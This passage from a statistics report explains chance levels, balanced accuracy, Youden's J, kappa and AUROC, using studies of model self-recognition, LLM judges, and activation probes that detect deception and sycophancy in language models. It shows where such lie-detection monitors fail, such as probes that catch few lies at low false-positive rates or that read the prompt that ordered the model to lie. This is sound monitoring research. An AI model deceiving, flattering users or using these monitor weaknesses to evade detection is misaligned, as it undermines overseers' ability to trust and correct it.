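If there is too little data to hold some back, the researcher can shuffle the labels, retrain and test every probe, and record the best score. Repeating this for 1,000 rounds gives a distribution of the best scores that luck alone can produce, and its average is the effective chance level. The real result's p-value is the share of rounds that match or beat it. Because all the probes in a round use the same shuffled labels, the method also accounts for the similarity between layers.

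An easy mistake is to pick the best layer first and then shuffle the labels for only that layer's probe. The shuffled scores will then average 0.50, and an accuracy of 0.60 on 100 items will appear to have a one-sided p-value of about 0.03. But the best of 32 independent useless probes will reach 0.60 about 60% of the time.

Even after a correct shuffle, researchers still need fresh data to find out how accurate the winning probe is.

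### When chance is too easy to beat

A classifier can score far above a correctly chosen chance level without doing what its name suggests. It can score well by using any difference between the two classes, and the easiest difference to find may be an accident of how the researchers built the test set.

Besides the yes/no task, for example, Barkhordar and Thapa showed models pairs of programming solutions and asked each model which one it had written. GPT-5 picked its own solution over Grok 4 Fast's 81.9% of the time, 31.9 percentage points above chance. But GPT-5 also wrote much longer solutions, and the rule "choose the longer one" was right 97.5% of the time on the same pairs. GPT-5 scored 15.6 points below that baseline.

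The same cue explains why some models did worse than guessing. DeepSeek-V3, which wrote short solutions, chose its own only 29% to 31% of the time. Across 14 pairings, a model's accuracy correlated at 0.93 with how often its solution was the longer one. Most of the models apparently picked the longer and better documented solution as their own, which was right for some and wrong for others. A score this far below chance shows that the model can distinguish the solutions but misidentifies which one is its own.

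Even if a simple rule scores higher than a model, the model may not be using that rule. Barkhordar and Thapa removed comments, type annotations and docstrings (short descriptions inside the code) from the solutions and gave the variables neutral names. Choosing the longer solution was still right 85.2% of the time on GPT-5's pairs with Grok, but GPT-5's accuracy fell to 45.2%. GPT-5 had probably been using the documentation rather than the length. Removing a suspected cue and testing again gives stronger evidence than comparing two scores.

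Baselines can also benefit from selection. Barkhordar and Thapa tried seven simple rules on each pairing and compared the model with the best one, which they acknowledge is a stricter comparison than using any single rule chosen beforehand. GPT-5.3-Codex, another OpenAI model, picked out Gemini's solutions from pairs by Gemini and GPT-5 with 76.2% accuracy, compared with 52.9% for the best rule. On the rewritten code, its accuracy fell to 57.8%, which was no longer significant after correction.

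Whether a cue like length should count as self-recognition depends on why the researcher is asking. Panickssery and colleagues point out that if a model recognises its writing by how wordy it is, then wordiness is how its self-recognition works. A developer who uses one copy of a model to check another's code might agree, since a checker that favours its own wordy style is biased however it recognises that style. But if the question is whether the model knows anything specific to itself, length shouldn't count, because it would lead the model to claim every long solution as its own.

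### A deception probe that may be reading the instructions

Shallow cues are harder to spot in a probe, because nobody can directly see what it responds to. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) trained probes on Gemma 3 models that answered 1,000 factual questions twice, once with a system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation) telling them to answer honestly and once with a system prompt telling them to give false answers. The best probes had an AUROC of at least 0.998.

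The probes did nearly as well on the earliest layers. In all four models, AUROC exceeded 0.98 within the first 15% to 20% of the layers, where the model has done little processing. Kumar suspected these probes might be picking up the system prompt, and so excluded the first 30% of layers when choosing the best layer.

Excluding them may not be enough, since later layers can carry the same information. The models didn't always manage to lie. Depending on the model, between 29% and 41% of the "deceptive" answers still contained the correct answer. If a probe detected false statements, it should do worse on these. For the two models that Kumar checked, it did just as well:

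| | AUROC on successful lies | AUROC on failed lies |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.998 | 0.999 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.000 | 0.998 |

The probe therefore seems to detect that the prompt told the model to lie, whether or not it lied. Kumar notes that it might instead be detecting an intention to deceive, which would be present in both cases and worth monitoring. The experiment can't distinguish the two, because the model would have had any such intention only when the prompt told it to lie.

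Kumar compared the probes with a stronger baseline than chance, a classifier that used only word patterns in the text. Its AUROC was between about 0.48 and 0.56, so the probes were almost as far above this baseline as they were above chance. This shows that they weren't relying on the wording that the text classifier could use. But a baseline only rules out the cues it can use, so the main worry remains. A rule based only on the system prompt would have sorted the answers perfectly, and no probe could have beaten it.

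Changing a cue can show whether a probe depends on it. When Kumar told the 27B model to answer in eight styles, including those of a pirate, a poet and a small child, the original probe's AUROC averaged 0.485. A probe trained on the original answers and four of the styles reached 0.983 on the other four. The new probe is therefore unlikely to depend on a particular style, but the honest and deceptive answers still came from different instructions, so it could be detecting those instructions more reliably across styles rather than detecting deception.

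### The outside view as a baseline

Some baselines are informative because they leave out the thing under test. Suppose a model correctly predicts that it will give in to a user's objections more often on law questions than on arithmetic. The prediction may be based on information about itself, or on a pattern common to language models in general.

Blandfort and Pawar tested this on 12 models and nine evaluations of behaviours such as giving in to pushback and lying under pressure. In every evaluation, they measured how often a model showed the behaviour in each of a range of situations, asked the model to predict those rates, and calculated the correlation between the predicted and measured rates. For a correlation, chance is 0 and a perfect positive linear relationship is 1.

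When the models could see the exact test questions, their predictions about themselves had an average correlation of 0.24 with their behaviour. That is above chance, and a paper could have presented it as evidence of self-knowledge. Blandfort and Pawar compared it with predictions that had less to do with the model:

| Source of the prediction | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| The model, asked about itself | 0.24 |
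| The model, asked about capable AI agents in general | 0.28 |
| Other models, asked about themselves | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

The model's predictions about itself scored 0.24 above chance but 0.04 below its predictions about AI agents in general. The question about AI agents in general is the fairest of the three controls, because the same model is given the same questions and only the subject changes. If the model had useful information about its own tendencies, asking it about itself should have produced better predictions.

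A model's gap over chance reflects any information that helps with the task, while its gap over an outside-view baseline measures how much better it does than someone could without knowledge specific to that model. The gap over the baseline is therefore a better test of self-knowledge, but a worse measure of whether the predictions are useful. Someone with no other way to forecast a model's behaviour may still find a correlation of 0.24 useful, whatever information produced it.

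A very strong baseline can make a test of self-knowledge unfair. Blandfort and Pawar don't think that self-prediction has to beat the average behaviour of other models, because that average comes from actual measurements and can be accurate when models behave alike. They use it to estimate how much there is for a model to know about itself. If r is the correlation between a model's behaviour and the average of the others, and c is the highest correlation that measurement noise allows, the share of reliable variation specific to the model is

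1 − (r / c)².

On a test of capability, where models mostly find the same subjects difficult, this share was only about 4%, so a model could know itself perfectly and still barely improve on the outside view. On evaluations of whether agents follow a company's policies, it was as high as 97%, so a model that can't beat the outside view there has missed something it might have known. The estimate is an upper bound because a model may be unable to report a stable quirk in its own behaviour.

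## Measuring the gap in balanced accuracy

The chance level of accuracy depends on the mix of cases and on how often the classifier says "yes". Balanced accuracy has a fixed chance level because it gives both classes the same weight:

balanced accuracy = (TPR + TNR) / 2.

*A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (Opitz, 2024) describes balanced accuracy as the probability of classifying a case correctly if we first pick a class at random and then pick a case at random from that class. Lies therefore count for half of the result, even if the test set has only ten of them among thousands of honest answers.

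Suppose a classifier's output has nothing to do with the class. If it flags a share q of the positives, it will on average flag the same share of the negatives. Its true-positive rate is q, its true-negative rate is 1 − q, and its balanced accuracy is

(q + 1 − q) / 2 = 0.5.

The q cancels out, and the formula doesn't include prevalence. A model that always answers "no" scores 0.5, and so does one that flags 90% of examples at random, whether lies make up half of the test set or 1% of it.

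Opitz examined accuracy, F1, Cohen's kappa and several other metrics, and found that only balanced accuracy and two close variants stay the same when the proportion of each class changes but the classifier's error rates within each class don't.

### Three ways to state the gap

Take a lie detector that flags 70% of lies and 40% of honest answers. Its balanced accuracy is (0.70 + 0.60) / 2 = 0.65. There are three ways to state how far that is above chance:

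- It is 15 percentage points above chance.
- It is 30% of the way from chance to perfect, because (0.65 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.30.
- Youden's J is 0.30. J is the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate, so the detector raises 30 more flags per 100 lies than per 100 honest answers.

For two classes, J equals the share of the way from chance to perfect, since both are twice the balanced accuracy minus one. J is 0 at chance, 1 for a perfect classifier and −1 for one that is always wrong.

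Opitz also interprets J as the profit per coin staked in a betting game, which shows why J doesn't reward guessing the larger class. Suppose 100 of 1,000 answers are lies, and a bookmaker offers fair odds. A correct bet on "lie" returns 10 coins for each coin staked, and a correct bet on "honest" returns about 1.11. Someone who stakes one coin on each of the detector's outputs gets back 700 coins from the 70 lies it catches and 600 from the 540 answers it correctly labels honest. The profit is 300 coins on a stake of 1,000, or 0.30 per coin, which is J. Someone who always bets on "honest" is right 900 times and breaks even.

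A paper might describe this detector as "30% better than chance", but the phrase is ambiguous. It could mean that the detector's balanced accuracy of 0.65 is 1.3 times the chance level of 0.5, or that it is 30% of the way from chance to perfect. These two calculations both give 30% only because 0.5 is halfway between 0 and 1. Some readers will take the phrase to mean 30 percentage points above chance, which would be a balanced accuracy of 0.80.

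With more than two classes the two calculations come apart. Balanced accuracy is then the average, over the k classes, of the share of each class that the classifier gets right. Chance is 1/k, and the rescaled score is

(balanced accuracy − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k).

Bai and colleagues' authorship task had ten equally common classes, so accuracy and balanced accuracy were the same, and chance was 10%. The better overall result was 10.9%. Dividing it by chance gives a 9% improvement, while the rescaling formula puts it 1% of the way from chance to perfect (0.009 / 0.9 = 0.01).

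Papers that report balanced accuracy for more than two classes should also give their formula. *Metrics and scoring*, part of the manual for the popular Python library scikit-learn, uses the definition above but notes that the literature has no consensus. One alternative averages the true-positive and true-negative rates for each class against all the others, then averages the results over the classes. Guessing evenly among ten classes gives a true-positive rate of 0.1 and a true-negative rate of 0.9 for each, so chance is 0.5 instead of 0.1. On ten equally common classes, a "balanced accuracy" of 0.55 could therefore mean that the classifier is right 55% of the time or only 19%, depending on the formula.

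### How a judge shrinks the difference between models

J has a direct practical meaning when researchers use a classifier to compare language models. A developer might run two models on the same prompts, have a judge flag the replies that break a rule, and compare the violation rates. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) works out how the judge's errors affect this comparison.

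Let x be the true share of replies that break the rule. The judge flags some of these correctly and some of the others wrongly, so the share it flags is

y = TPR × x + FPR × (1 − x) = FPR + J × x.

If two models' true rates differ by Δx, the false-positive rate adds the same amount to both and drops out of the difference:

Δy = J × Δx.

A judge with a J of 0.5 halves every measured difference in violation rate between models. With a J of 0, all models appear to have the same rate.

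Collot and colleagues, who work at Meta, give an example from a proprietary set of 1,000 labelled replies, 83 of which (8.3%) were violations.

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Violations caught, of 83 | 63 | 47 |
| Acceptable replies wrongly flagged, of 917 | 133 | 69 |
| True-positive rate | 0.76 | 0.57 |
| True-negative rate | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| Accuracy | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.81 | 0.75 |
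| Youden's J | 0.61 | 0.49 |

A is the better judge by balanced accuracy, but B is better by accuracy, with 105 errors to A's 153. A judge that never flagged anything would be more accurate than both, with only 83 errors.

Suppose one model breaks the rule in 5% of its replies and another in 15%. Judge A would flag about 17.6% and 23.7% of their replies, and Judge B about 10.0% and 14.9%. The true difference of 10 points shrinks to about 6 points under A and 5 under B. Both judges overstate the first model's rate, but B's figures are closer to the true rates. J therefore shows how well a judge preserves differences between models, not how accurately it estimates each model's rate.

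Researchers can reverse the distortion if they know the judge's rates. Rearranging the formula gives

x = (y − FPR) / J,

which turns 17.6% and 23.7% back into 5% and 15%. Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to language-model judges, estimating the two rates from a separate set of labelled examples.

The correction works badly for a judge near chance, because it divides every error by J. If the measured share is off by one percentage point, the corrected share is off by 1.6 points for Judge A, but by 20 points for a judge with a J of 0.05. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) also warns that the correction becomes unstable when J is small.

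Both the correction and the shrinkage formula assume that the judge makes errors at the same rates on every model. Collot and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption can fail, since language-model judges sometimes favour replies from models related to them. Suppose two models both break the rule in 5% of replies, but the judge wrongly flags 14.5% of one model's acceptable replies and 18% of the other's. The judge will then show a difference of about 3 points between the models, even though they break the rule equally often.

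The correction assumes that the judge's true-positive and true-negative rates carry over from the labelled data to the rest, and researchers often can't check this for all of their data. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used the correction to study how much human and AI reviewers of scientific papers overlap. The judge had a true-positive rate of 0.871 and a true-negative rate of 0.968, so J was 0.84, high enough to keep the correction stable. But those rates came from 164 labelled pairs, none of which compared two human reviewers, and the study applied them to 65,704 pairs that included such comparisons. The paper calls this assumption plausible but untested.

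### Choosing between judges

Collot and colleagues recommend choosing the judge with the highest balanced accuracy. They tested this advice in 100,000 simulated scenarios. Each scenario had three judges, with true-positive and false-positive rates drawn at random between 0 and 1, and five models with violation rates between 1% and 50%. The best judge was the one that ordered the most pairs of models correctly. Choosing by balanced accuracy on a separate labelled set picked that judge 75.2% of the time, compared with 67.5% for accuracy and 61.7% for F1. Accuracy did worst when violations were very rare in the labelled set.

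These percentages may not carry over to real judges. The simulation draws both rates at random, so half of its judges are worse than chance, and developers would rarely consider using such a judge. The paper also gives different sample sizes for the same results. The main text lists 200 replies per model and 800 labelled examples, while the appendix lists 2,000 of each.

A larger problem is that J measures how much of a difference remains after the judge's errors, but not how much noise false alarms add. Suppose Judges A and B each assess 1,000 independent replies from the model with 5% violations and 1,000 from the model with 15%. The measured difference is 6.1 points with a standard error of 1.8 under A, and 4.9 points with a standard error of 1.5 under B. That is 3.4 standard errors under A and 3.3 under B, so A is only slightly better for detecting the difference, despite its higher J.

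In Collot and colleagues' second example, the judge with the higher balanced accuracy may be the wrong choice. The labelled set had 200 positives and 800 negatives. One judge caught 50 of the positives and wrongly flagged 20 of the negatives, for a balanced accuracy of 0.61. The other caught 40 of the positives and flagged none of the negatives, for a balanced accuracy of 0.60. Collot and colleagues call the first judge better. But if two models have true rates of 10% and 20%, and each judge assesses 1,000 replies from each model, the expected difference between the shares of replies flagged is 2.1 standard errors under the first judge and 2.6 under the second. The first judge would need about 50% more replies to separate the models equally well.

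Balanced accuracy still seems a much better default than accuracy for choosing a judge. But when two judges have a similar J and violations are uncommon, the one with fewer false alarms may be better.

### The dispute over Cohen's kappa

Cohen's kappa is an older way to correct a score for chance. Psychologists and other researchers use it to measure how well two people agree when they label the same items:

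kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

For a classifier, observed agreement is its accuracy, and chance agreement is its average accuracy after shuffling the labels.

Sharma, Agarwal and Sirts (2025), in *Towards Consistent Detection of Cognitive Distortions*, propose kappa as an effect size for classifiers. Cognitive distortions are biased patterns of thinking, such as concluding from one failed interview that you will never get a job. They trained classifiers to find these distortions in texts, using human labels for some and labels from GPT-4 models for others. The two kinds of label had different class distributions, so the raw scores weren't comparable, and the researchers wanted a scale on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect for every dataset.

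Their score is close to Cohen's kappa, but it uses weighted F1 in place of observed agreement. Weighted F1 is the average of each class's F1 score, weighted by how common the class is. Their chance level is the weighted F1 of someone who guesses each class as often as it occurs, which equals the sum of the squared class shares.

One of their comparisons shows that rescaling can rank results differently from subtracting chance. When the task was to decide whether a text contained any distortion, one classifier scored 0.854 on GPT-4's labels and another scored 0.770 on the human labels. The rescaled scores were 0.572 and 0.481, which imply chance levels of about 0.66 and 0.56. The gap over chance was therefore about 0.20 with GPT-4's labels and 0.21 with the human ones. The result on human labels is slightly ahead after subtracting chance, but the result on GPT-4's labels is clearly ahead after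 rescaling, because its higher chance level left less room for improvement. Two-class balanced accuracy can't produce this conflict, since its chance level is always 0.5.

Collot and colleagues argue that kappa measures consistency between two raters, so correcting for chance is irrelevant when the true labels are known. According to scikit-learn's manual, too, kappa is meant for comparing human annotators, not a classifier with the truth. The objection to correcting for chance seems too strong, because a classifier can match many true labels by luck, and J itself measures performance relative to chance.

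Their other objection, that kappa changes with prevalence, is more serious. It is easy to check by holding the rates of Judges A and B fixed and changing only the share of violations:

| Prevalence | Kappa, Judge A | Kappa, Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.61 | 0.49 |
| 8.3% | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| 1% | 0.08 | 0.11 |

Neither judge has become worse at recognising violations, yet both scores fall sharply, and the judges' ranking reverses between 50% and 8.3% prevalence. *Why Cohen's Kappa should be avoided as performance measure in classification* (Delgado and Tibau, 2019) also reports that a worse classifier can get a higher kappa on unbalanced data. The Matthews correlation, which is the correlation between verdicts and true labels, depends on prevalence too, although Chicco, Tötsch and Jurman (2021) prefer it in *The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is more reliable than balanced accuracy*.

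Opitz shows that kappa equals the rescaled balanced accuracy when every class is equally common. For two classes, the rescaled balanced accuracy is J, so Judge A's kappa at 50% prevalence is the same as its J of 0.61. At any other prevalence, kappa depends on the mix of cases as well as on the classifier. This can be useful if the test set has the same mix as the setting where the classifier will be used. But it makes kappa a poor basis for comparing studies whose test sets have different mixes, which is what Sharma and colleagues wanted to use it for.

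### What one balanced accuracy can hide

Balanced accuracy describes a classifier at one threshold. A model that refuses to claim any text as its own scores exactly 0.5, even if its confidence is consistently higher for the texts it wrote. GPT-4 came close to this in Panickssery and colleagues' test with single summaries. A balanced accuracy near 0.5 may therefore mean that the scores carry no information or that the threshold is in a bad place. (AUROC, which needs no threshold, can help to tell these apart.)

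Choosing the threshold that maximises balanced accuracy is reasonable if the reported figure comes from different data. Suppose a detector gives meaningless scores to 100 lies and 100 honest answers, and a researcher tries every threshold and keeps the best. The balanced accuracy will average about 0.54, or about 0.59 with 20 of each. The 53.7% ceiling in Franz and von Luxburg's reanalysis was raised by the same kind of search. Collot and colleagues recommend choosing the threshold that maximises J on labelled data kept separate from the final test set.

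Balanced accuracy also treats the two error rates as equally important. Missing an extra 10% of lies lowers it by exactly as much as wrongly flagging an extra 10% of honest answers, whatever the two errors cost. Very different detectors can therefore have the same score:

| | Detector E | Detector F |
|---|---|---|
| Lies caught, per 100 | 95 | 31 |
| Honest answers wrongly flagged, per 100 | 65 | 1 |
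| Balanced accuracy | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Youden's J | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Detector E misses few lies but flags most honest answers, so a flag from it is weak evidence that an answer is a lie. Detector F misses more than two-thirds of the lies, but an answer it flags is worth checking. Papers should report the true-positive and false-positive rates next to the balanced accuracy, because readers can calculate the balanced accuracy from the two rates but not the reverse.

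## Measuring the gap in AUROC

AUROC is the probability that a random positive scores higher than a random negative, with ties counting as half. Because it depends on the order of all the scores, it can reflect information that balanced accuracy does not.

### Counting pairs

On a small test set, AUROC is easy to work out by hand. Suppose a lie detector gives three lies scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and three honest answers scores of 0.7, 0.4 and 0.2. Matching each lie with each honest answer makes nine pairs. For each pair, the detector earns one point if the lie has the higher score and half a point if the scores tie.

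| | Honest, 0.7 | Honest, 0.4 | Honest, 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lie, 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Lie, 0.6 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Lie, 0.4 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

The total is 6.5 points out of 9, for an AUROC of 0.72.

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so squaring all six would leave it at 0.72. Prevalence doesn't affect it, because every pair contains one lie and one honest answer, however many of each there are. If the scores carry no information, the lie is as likely to score below the honest answer as above it, and AUROC averages 0.5. An AUROC below 0.5 means that lies tend to score lower than honest answers. If a detector has an AUROC of 0.20, reversing its scores would raise its AUROC to 0.80.

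AUROC stands for the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate at every threshold. In the example, the detector catches one lie at a threshold of 0.9, adds a false alarm at 0.7, catches a second lie at 0.6, and so on until it flags everything. The curve fits inside a square with sides of length 1, and the area beneath it is 0.72, the same as the detector's share of the points.

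Statisticians know the 6.5 points as the Mann-Whitney U statistic, which they use to test whether one group's values tend to be higher than another's. Dividing U by the number of pairs turns this test statistic into an effect size:

AUROC = U / (m × n),

where m is the number of positives and n the number of negatives. (Some software reports U for whichever group has the smaller value, in which case this gives one minus the AUROC.) If the scores carry no information and there are no ties, the standard error of AUROC is

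√((m + n + 1) / (12 × m × n)).

With 100 lies and 100 honest answers, the standard error of AUROC under chance is 0.041, so an AUROC of 0.58 is significantly better than chance at the 0.05 level. With 1,000 of each, 0.525 is enough, and with 10,000 of each, 0.508. As with accuracy, then, knowing that an AUROC is significant doesn't tell the reader how far above chance it is. With only three of each, even a perfect AUROC isn't significant. Its two-sided p-value is 0.10, because random scores would rank all three lies above the honest answers one time in 20, and all three below them equally often.

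Some papers rescale AUROC to 2 × AUROC − 1, which is 0 at chance and 1 for a perfect classifier. Statisticians call the rescaled value the rank-biserial correlation. It is the share of pairs that the classifier orders correctly minus the share that it orders wrongly. In the example, six pairs are right, two are wrong and one is tied, so the value is (6 − 2)/9, or 0.44.

### Pairwise choices and yes/no answers

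Some experiments measure AUROC under another name, such as accuracy on a forced-choice task. If the model in the self-recognition tests judges each text in a pair separately and picks the one that seems more like its own writing, its accuracy is the share of pairs it orders correctly, which estimates AUROC.

The estimate will be too close to 0.5 if the model tends to pick whichever text comes first, so researchers should show each pair in both orders. It may also be too high if both texts in each pair answer the same prompt, because AUROC over all the texts includes harder comparisons, such as between a poem and a technical explanation.

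A classifier that only answers yes or no also has an AUROC, which equals its balanced accuracy. Muschelli (2019), in *ROC and AUC with a Binary Predictor*, gives the proof. Count "yes" as a score of 1 and "no" as 0, then draw a random positive and a random negative. The positive wins if the classifier flags it and doesn't flag the negative, which has a probability of TPR × TNR. The two tie if the classifier flags both or neither. Counting ties as half,

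AUROC = TPR × TNR + ½ × [TPR × (1 − TNR) + (1 − TPR) × TNR] = (TPR + TNR) / 2.

In Muschelli's example, the classifier flags 50 of 85 positives and correctly leaves 52 of 84 negatives unflagged, so both metrics are 0.604. But one command in the statistics program Stata gives ties no credit and reports an AUROC of 0.364 for the same data. Although 0.364 is below 0.5, it is better than chance under this rule, because a classifier that flags half of all cases at random would score only 0.25.

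Turning scores into yes/no verdicts usually loses information. The lie detector in this report's first example had a balanced accuracy of 0.60 at thresholds of both 0.5 and 0.8. Someone who saw only its verdicts at either threshold would calculate an AUROC of 0.60. Using both thresholds to sort the answers into three bands, and counting answers in the same band as ties, gives an AUROC of 0.64. Comparing the AUROC of a yes/no judge with that of a probe that outputs scores therefore favours the probe. Muschelli suggests setting the classifier that outputs scores to its best threshold before comparing it with the yes/no classifier.

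### Equal gaps are not equal effects

A gap of 0.10 in AUROC is usually a weaker result than a gap of 0.10 in balanced accuracy. To see how much weaker, suppose the scores for lies and the scores for honest answers are each normally distributed, with the same standard deviation. Let d be the distance between the two means, measured in standard deviations.

The difference between a random lie's score and a random honest answer's score then has an average of d. Its standard deviation is √2, because it combines the variation of two scores. AUROC is the probability that this difference is above zero:

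AUROC = Φ(d / √2), and so d = √2 × Φ⁻¹(AUROC),

where Φ is the normal distribution function used earlier and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse.

The best threshold is halfway between the two averages, as it was for the reaction times in Franz and von Luxburg's reanalysis. The best balanced accuracy is therefore Φ(d/2).

The same assumption also gives the true-positive rate at a 1% false-positive rate, which is the share of lies the detector catches when it flags one in a hundred honest answers. The threshold is then 2.33 standard deviations above the average score for honest answers, so the detector catches a fraction Φ(d − 2.33) of the lies.

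| AUROC | Separation d | Best balanced accuracy | TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 1% |
| 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.57 | 2% |
| 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.64 | 6% |
| 0.80 | 1.19 | 0.72 | 13% |
| 0.90 | 1.81 | 0.82 | 30% |
| 0.95 | 2.33 | 0.88 | 50% |
| 0.99 | 3.29 | 0.95 | 83% |

An AUROC of 0.60 corresponds to a best balanced accuracy of 0.57, and a best balanced accuracy of 0.60 corresponds to an AUROC of 0.64. For weak classifiers, the gap in AUROC is about √2 (1.4) times the gap in balanced accuracy. Readers need to know whether an AUROC was computed from scores or from yes/no verdicts, because the two gaps are equal when it was computed from verdicts.

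In Panickssery and colleagues' self-recognition experiment, GPT-4's 73.5% accuracy on pairs converts to a balanced accuracy of only about 0.67 on single texts, even with the best possible threshold. We should therefore expect some of the advantage that St. Amand and colleagues found for pairs even if a model recognises its writing equally well in both formats.

Equal increases in AUROC don't produce equal increases in separation either. Going from 0.60 to 0.70 adds 0.38, while going from 0.90 to 0.99 adds 1.48. The last column of the table changes even less evenly. A detector with an AUROC of 0.80 is 60% of the way from chance to perfect on the rescaled measure, but it misses 87% of lies at a 1% false-positive rate.

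### When the spreads differ

AUROC is the probability of ordering a pair correctly whatever the scores look like. The other columns of the table depend on the assumption of normal scores with equal spread, and the last one is especially sensitive to it. Here are three detectors with normal scores and an AUROC of 0.80:

| Spread of lies' scores, compared with honest answers' | TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|
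| Half as wide | 0.3% |
| Equally wide | 13% |
| Twice as wide | 41% |

If the lies' scores are narrowly spread, most lies rank moderately high but almost none score above the most suspicious honest answers. At a 1% false-positive rate, the detector then catches fewer than 1% of the lies, which is worse than flagging answers at random. If the lies' scores are widely spread, some lies stand out clearly while others score as less suspicious than the average honest answer.

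Scores can be useful even when AUROC is 0.5. If scores for lies and honest answers are normally distributed with the same average, but the lies' scores are twice as spread out, AUROC is exactly 0.5, yet the detector would catch 12% of lies at a 1% false-positive rate.

### Probes for deception, high stakes and sycophancy

Results from Bajwa and Poesio (2026) show how far apart the two metrics can be in practice. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, they trained probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, to detect deception, conversations with serious consequences ("high stakes"), and sycophancy, which here means agreeing with a user's false claim.

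Each probe uses a direction in the model's activations to separate cases with the behaviour from cases without it. Bajwa and Poesio found this direction either by taking the difference between the two classes' average activations or by logistic regression, a standard method for fitting a boundary. They also had to choose which tokens (words or parts of words) to score. Some probes used only the last token, some averaged over all tokens, and one learned how much weight to give each token.

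For deception, the training data consisted of true facts with the last five words cut off. A system prompt told the model that it was either an honest or a deceptive assistant, and the probe read only the unfinished fact, which was identical in both versions. Bajwa and Poesio tested the probes on facts held back from training, then on two new datasets:

- **AI Liar** has 54 examples. The honest and deceptive versions again contain the same answer, and only the situation described in the system prompt differs.
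- **Roleplaying** has 742 examples, in which a character has a reason to lie. The situation stays the same and the answer itself is either honest or deceptive.

The table gives the results on the held-back facts and on the two new datasets combined. The 95% intervals come from the bootstrap, which recalculates AUROC on many random resamples of the data.

| Deception probe | AUROC, held-back facts | AUROC, new datasets | TPR at 1% FPR, new datasets |
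|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means, last token | 0.948 [0.91, 0.98] | 0.696 [0.66, 0.73] | 3.3% |
| Difference of means, average | 1.000 [1.00, 1.00] | 0.679 [0.64, 0.72] | 1.8% |
| Logistic regression, last token | 0.996 [0.99, 1.00] | 0.571 [0.53, 0.61] | 2.3% |
| Logistic regression, average | 1.000 [1.00, 1.00] | 0.722 [0.69, 0.76] | 7.5% |
| Logistic regression, learned attention | 1.000 [1.00, 1.00] | 0.685 [0.65, 0.72] | 5.5% |

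All five intervals for the new datasets exclude 0.5, so a paper could truthfully say that every probe detected deception significantly better than chance. But the best probe caught fewer than 8% of the deceptive answers at a 1% false-positive rate, and the others caught even fewer. These rates are close to the 2% to 7% expected under the normal assumption for AUROCs in this range.

Roleplaying supplies most of the cases, so the combined figures hide a large difference between the two datasets. Four of the five probes had AUROCs above 0.95 on AI Liar, but the range on Roleplaying was 0.554 to 0.706. Bajwa and Poesio suggest that AI Liar is easier because it resembles the training data, with only the system prompt distinguishing honesty from deception. If so, the probes may have learned to recognise a deceptive setup rather than a deceptive answer, which was also the worry about Kumar's probes.

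The weakest probe on Roleplaying had an AUROC of 0.554, with an interval from 0.51 to 0.60. At a 1% false-positive rate, it caught 1.1% of the deceptive answers, or about four out of 371, which is about what flagging answers at random would catch. The difference-of-means probe on the last token also caught only 1.1%, even though its AUROC was 0.669.

The other two behaviours follow the same pattern. Each cell below gives AUROC, then the true-positive rate at a 1% false-positive rate. The new data was real conversations for high stakes and arithmetic claims for sycophancy.

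| Probe | High stakes, held-back data | High stakes, new data | Sycophancy, held-back data | Sycophancy, new data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means, last token | 0.885, 31% | 0.687, 2.5% | 0.976, 86% | 0.879, 20% |
| Difference of means, average | 0.962, 40% | 0.737, 2.3% | 0.928, 60% | 0.802, 1.8% |
| Logistic regression, last token | 0.968, 68% | 0.686, 5.5% | 0.975, 86% | 0.847, 5.2% |
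| Logistic regression, average | 0.993, 86% | 0.774, 5.1% | 0.970, 79% | 0.825, 4.6% |
| Logistic regression, learned attention | 0.996, 94% | 0.755, 7.3% | 0.974, 87% | 0.861, 5.0% |

The 95% intervals for these AUROCs extend no more than about 0.03 from the estimates, so they all exclude 0.5 by a wide margin.

On the held-back high-stakes data, two probes had AUROCs of 0.962 and 0.968, but at a 1% false-positive rate they caught 40% and 68% of the positives, respectively. The normal assumption predicts 57% and 62%. It fails more badly for sycophancy on the new data, where it predicts a true-positive rate of 13% from an AUROC of 0.802, but the actual rate was 1.8%.

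The way Bajwa and Poesio built the sycophancy data may explain this. Their negatives include replies that agree with a user who is right, which made up 29% of the negatives in training. Imagine a probe that detects agreement and nothing else. It would rank every sycophantic reply above every disagreement, but against honest agreements it would win only half the time. Its AUROC would be

0.71 × 1 + 0.29 × 0.5 = 0.855.

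To keep its false-positive rate at 1%, this probe could flag only 3.4% of the honest agreements (0.01 / 0.29). It can't tell these from sycophantic replies, so it would catch only 3.4% of those too. On the arithmetic claims, three of the real probes came close to this pattern, with AUROCs between 0.825 and 0.861 and true-positive rates of about 5%. They may also rely on agreement, but that is only a guess. It assumes a similar share of honest agreements in the arithmetic data, and Bajwa and Poesio acknowledge that they didn't test for it.

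These results shouldn't count as evidence that probes in general are this weak. Bajwa and Poesio note that other researchers reported AUROCs of 0.964 on Roleplaying and about 0.96 on the high-stakes conversations, using similar methods on models with 70 billion parameters instead of 8 billion. They think model size is the most plausible reason for the difference.

### Thresholds that nobody would use

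Critics of AUROC object that it gives weight to every threshold, including useless ones. Half the width of the ROC curve covers false-positive rates above 50%, where a detector flags most honest answers. The part below a 1% false-positive rate covers only 1% of the width, so it can contribute at most 0.01 to AUROC. Two detectors could therefore differ completely in this range and still have AUROCs within 0.01 of each other.

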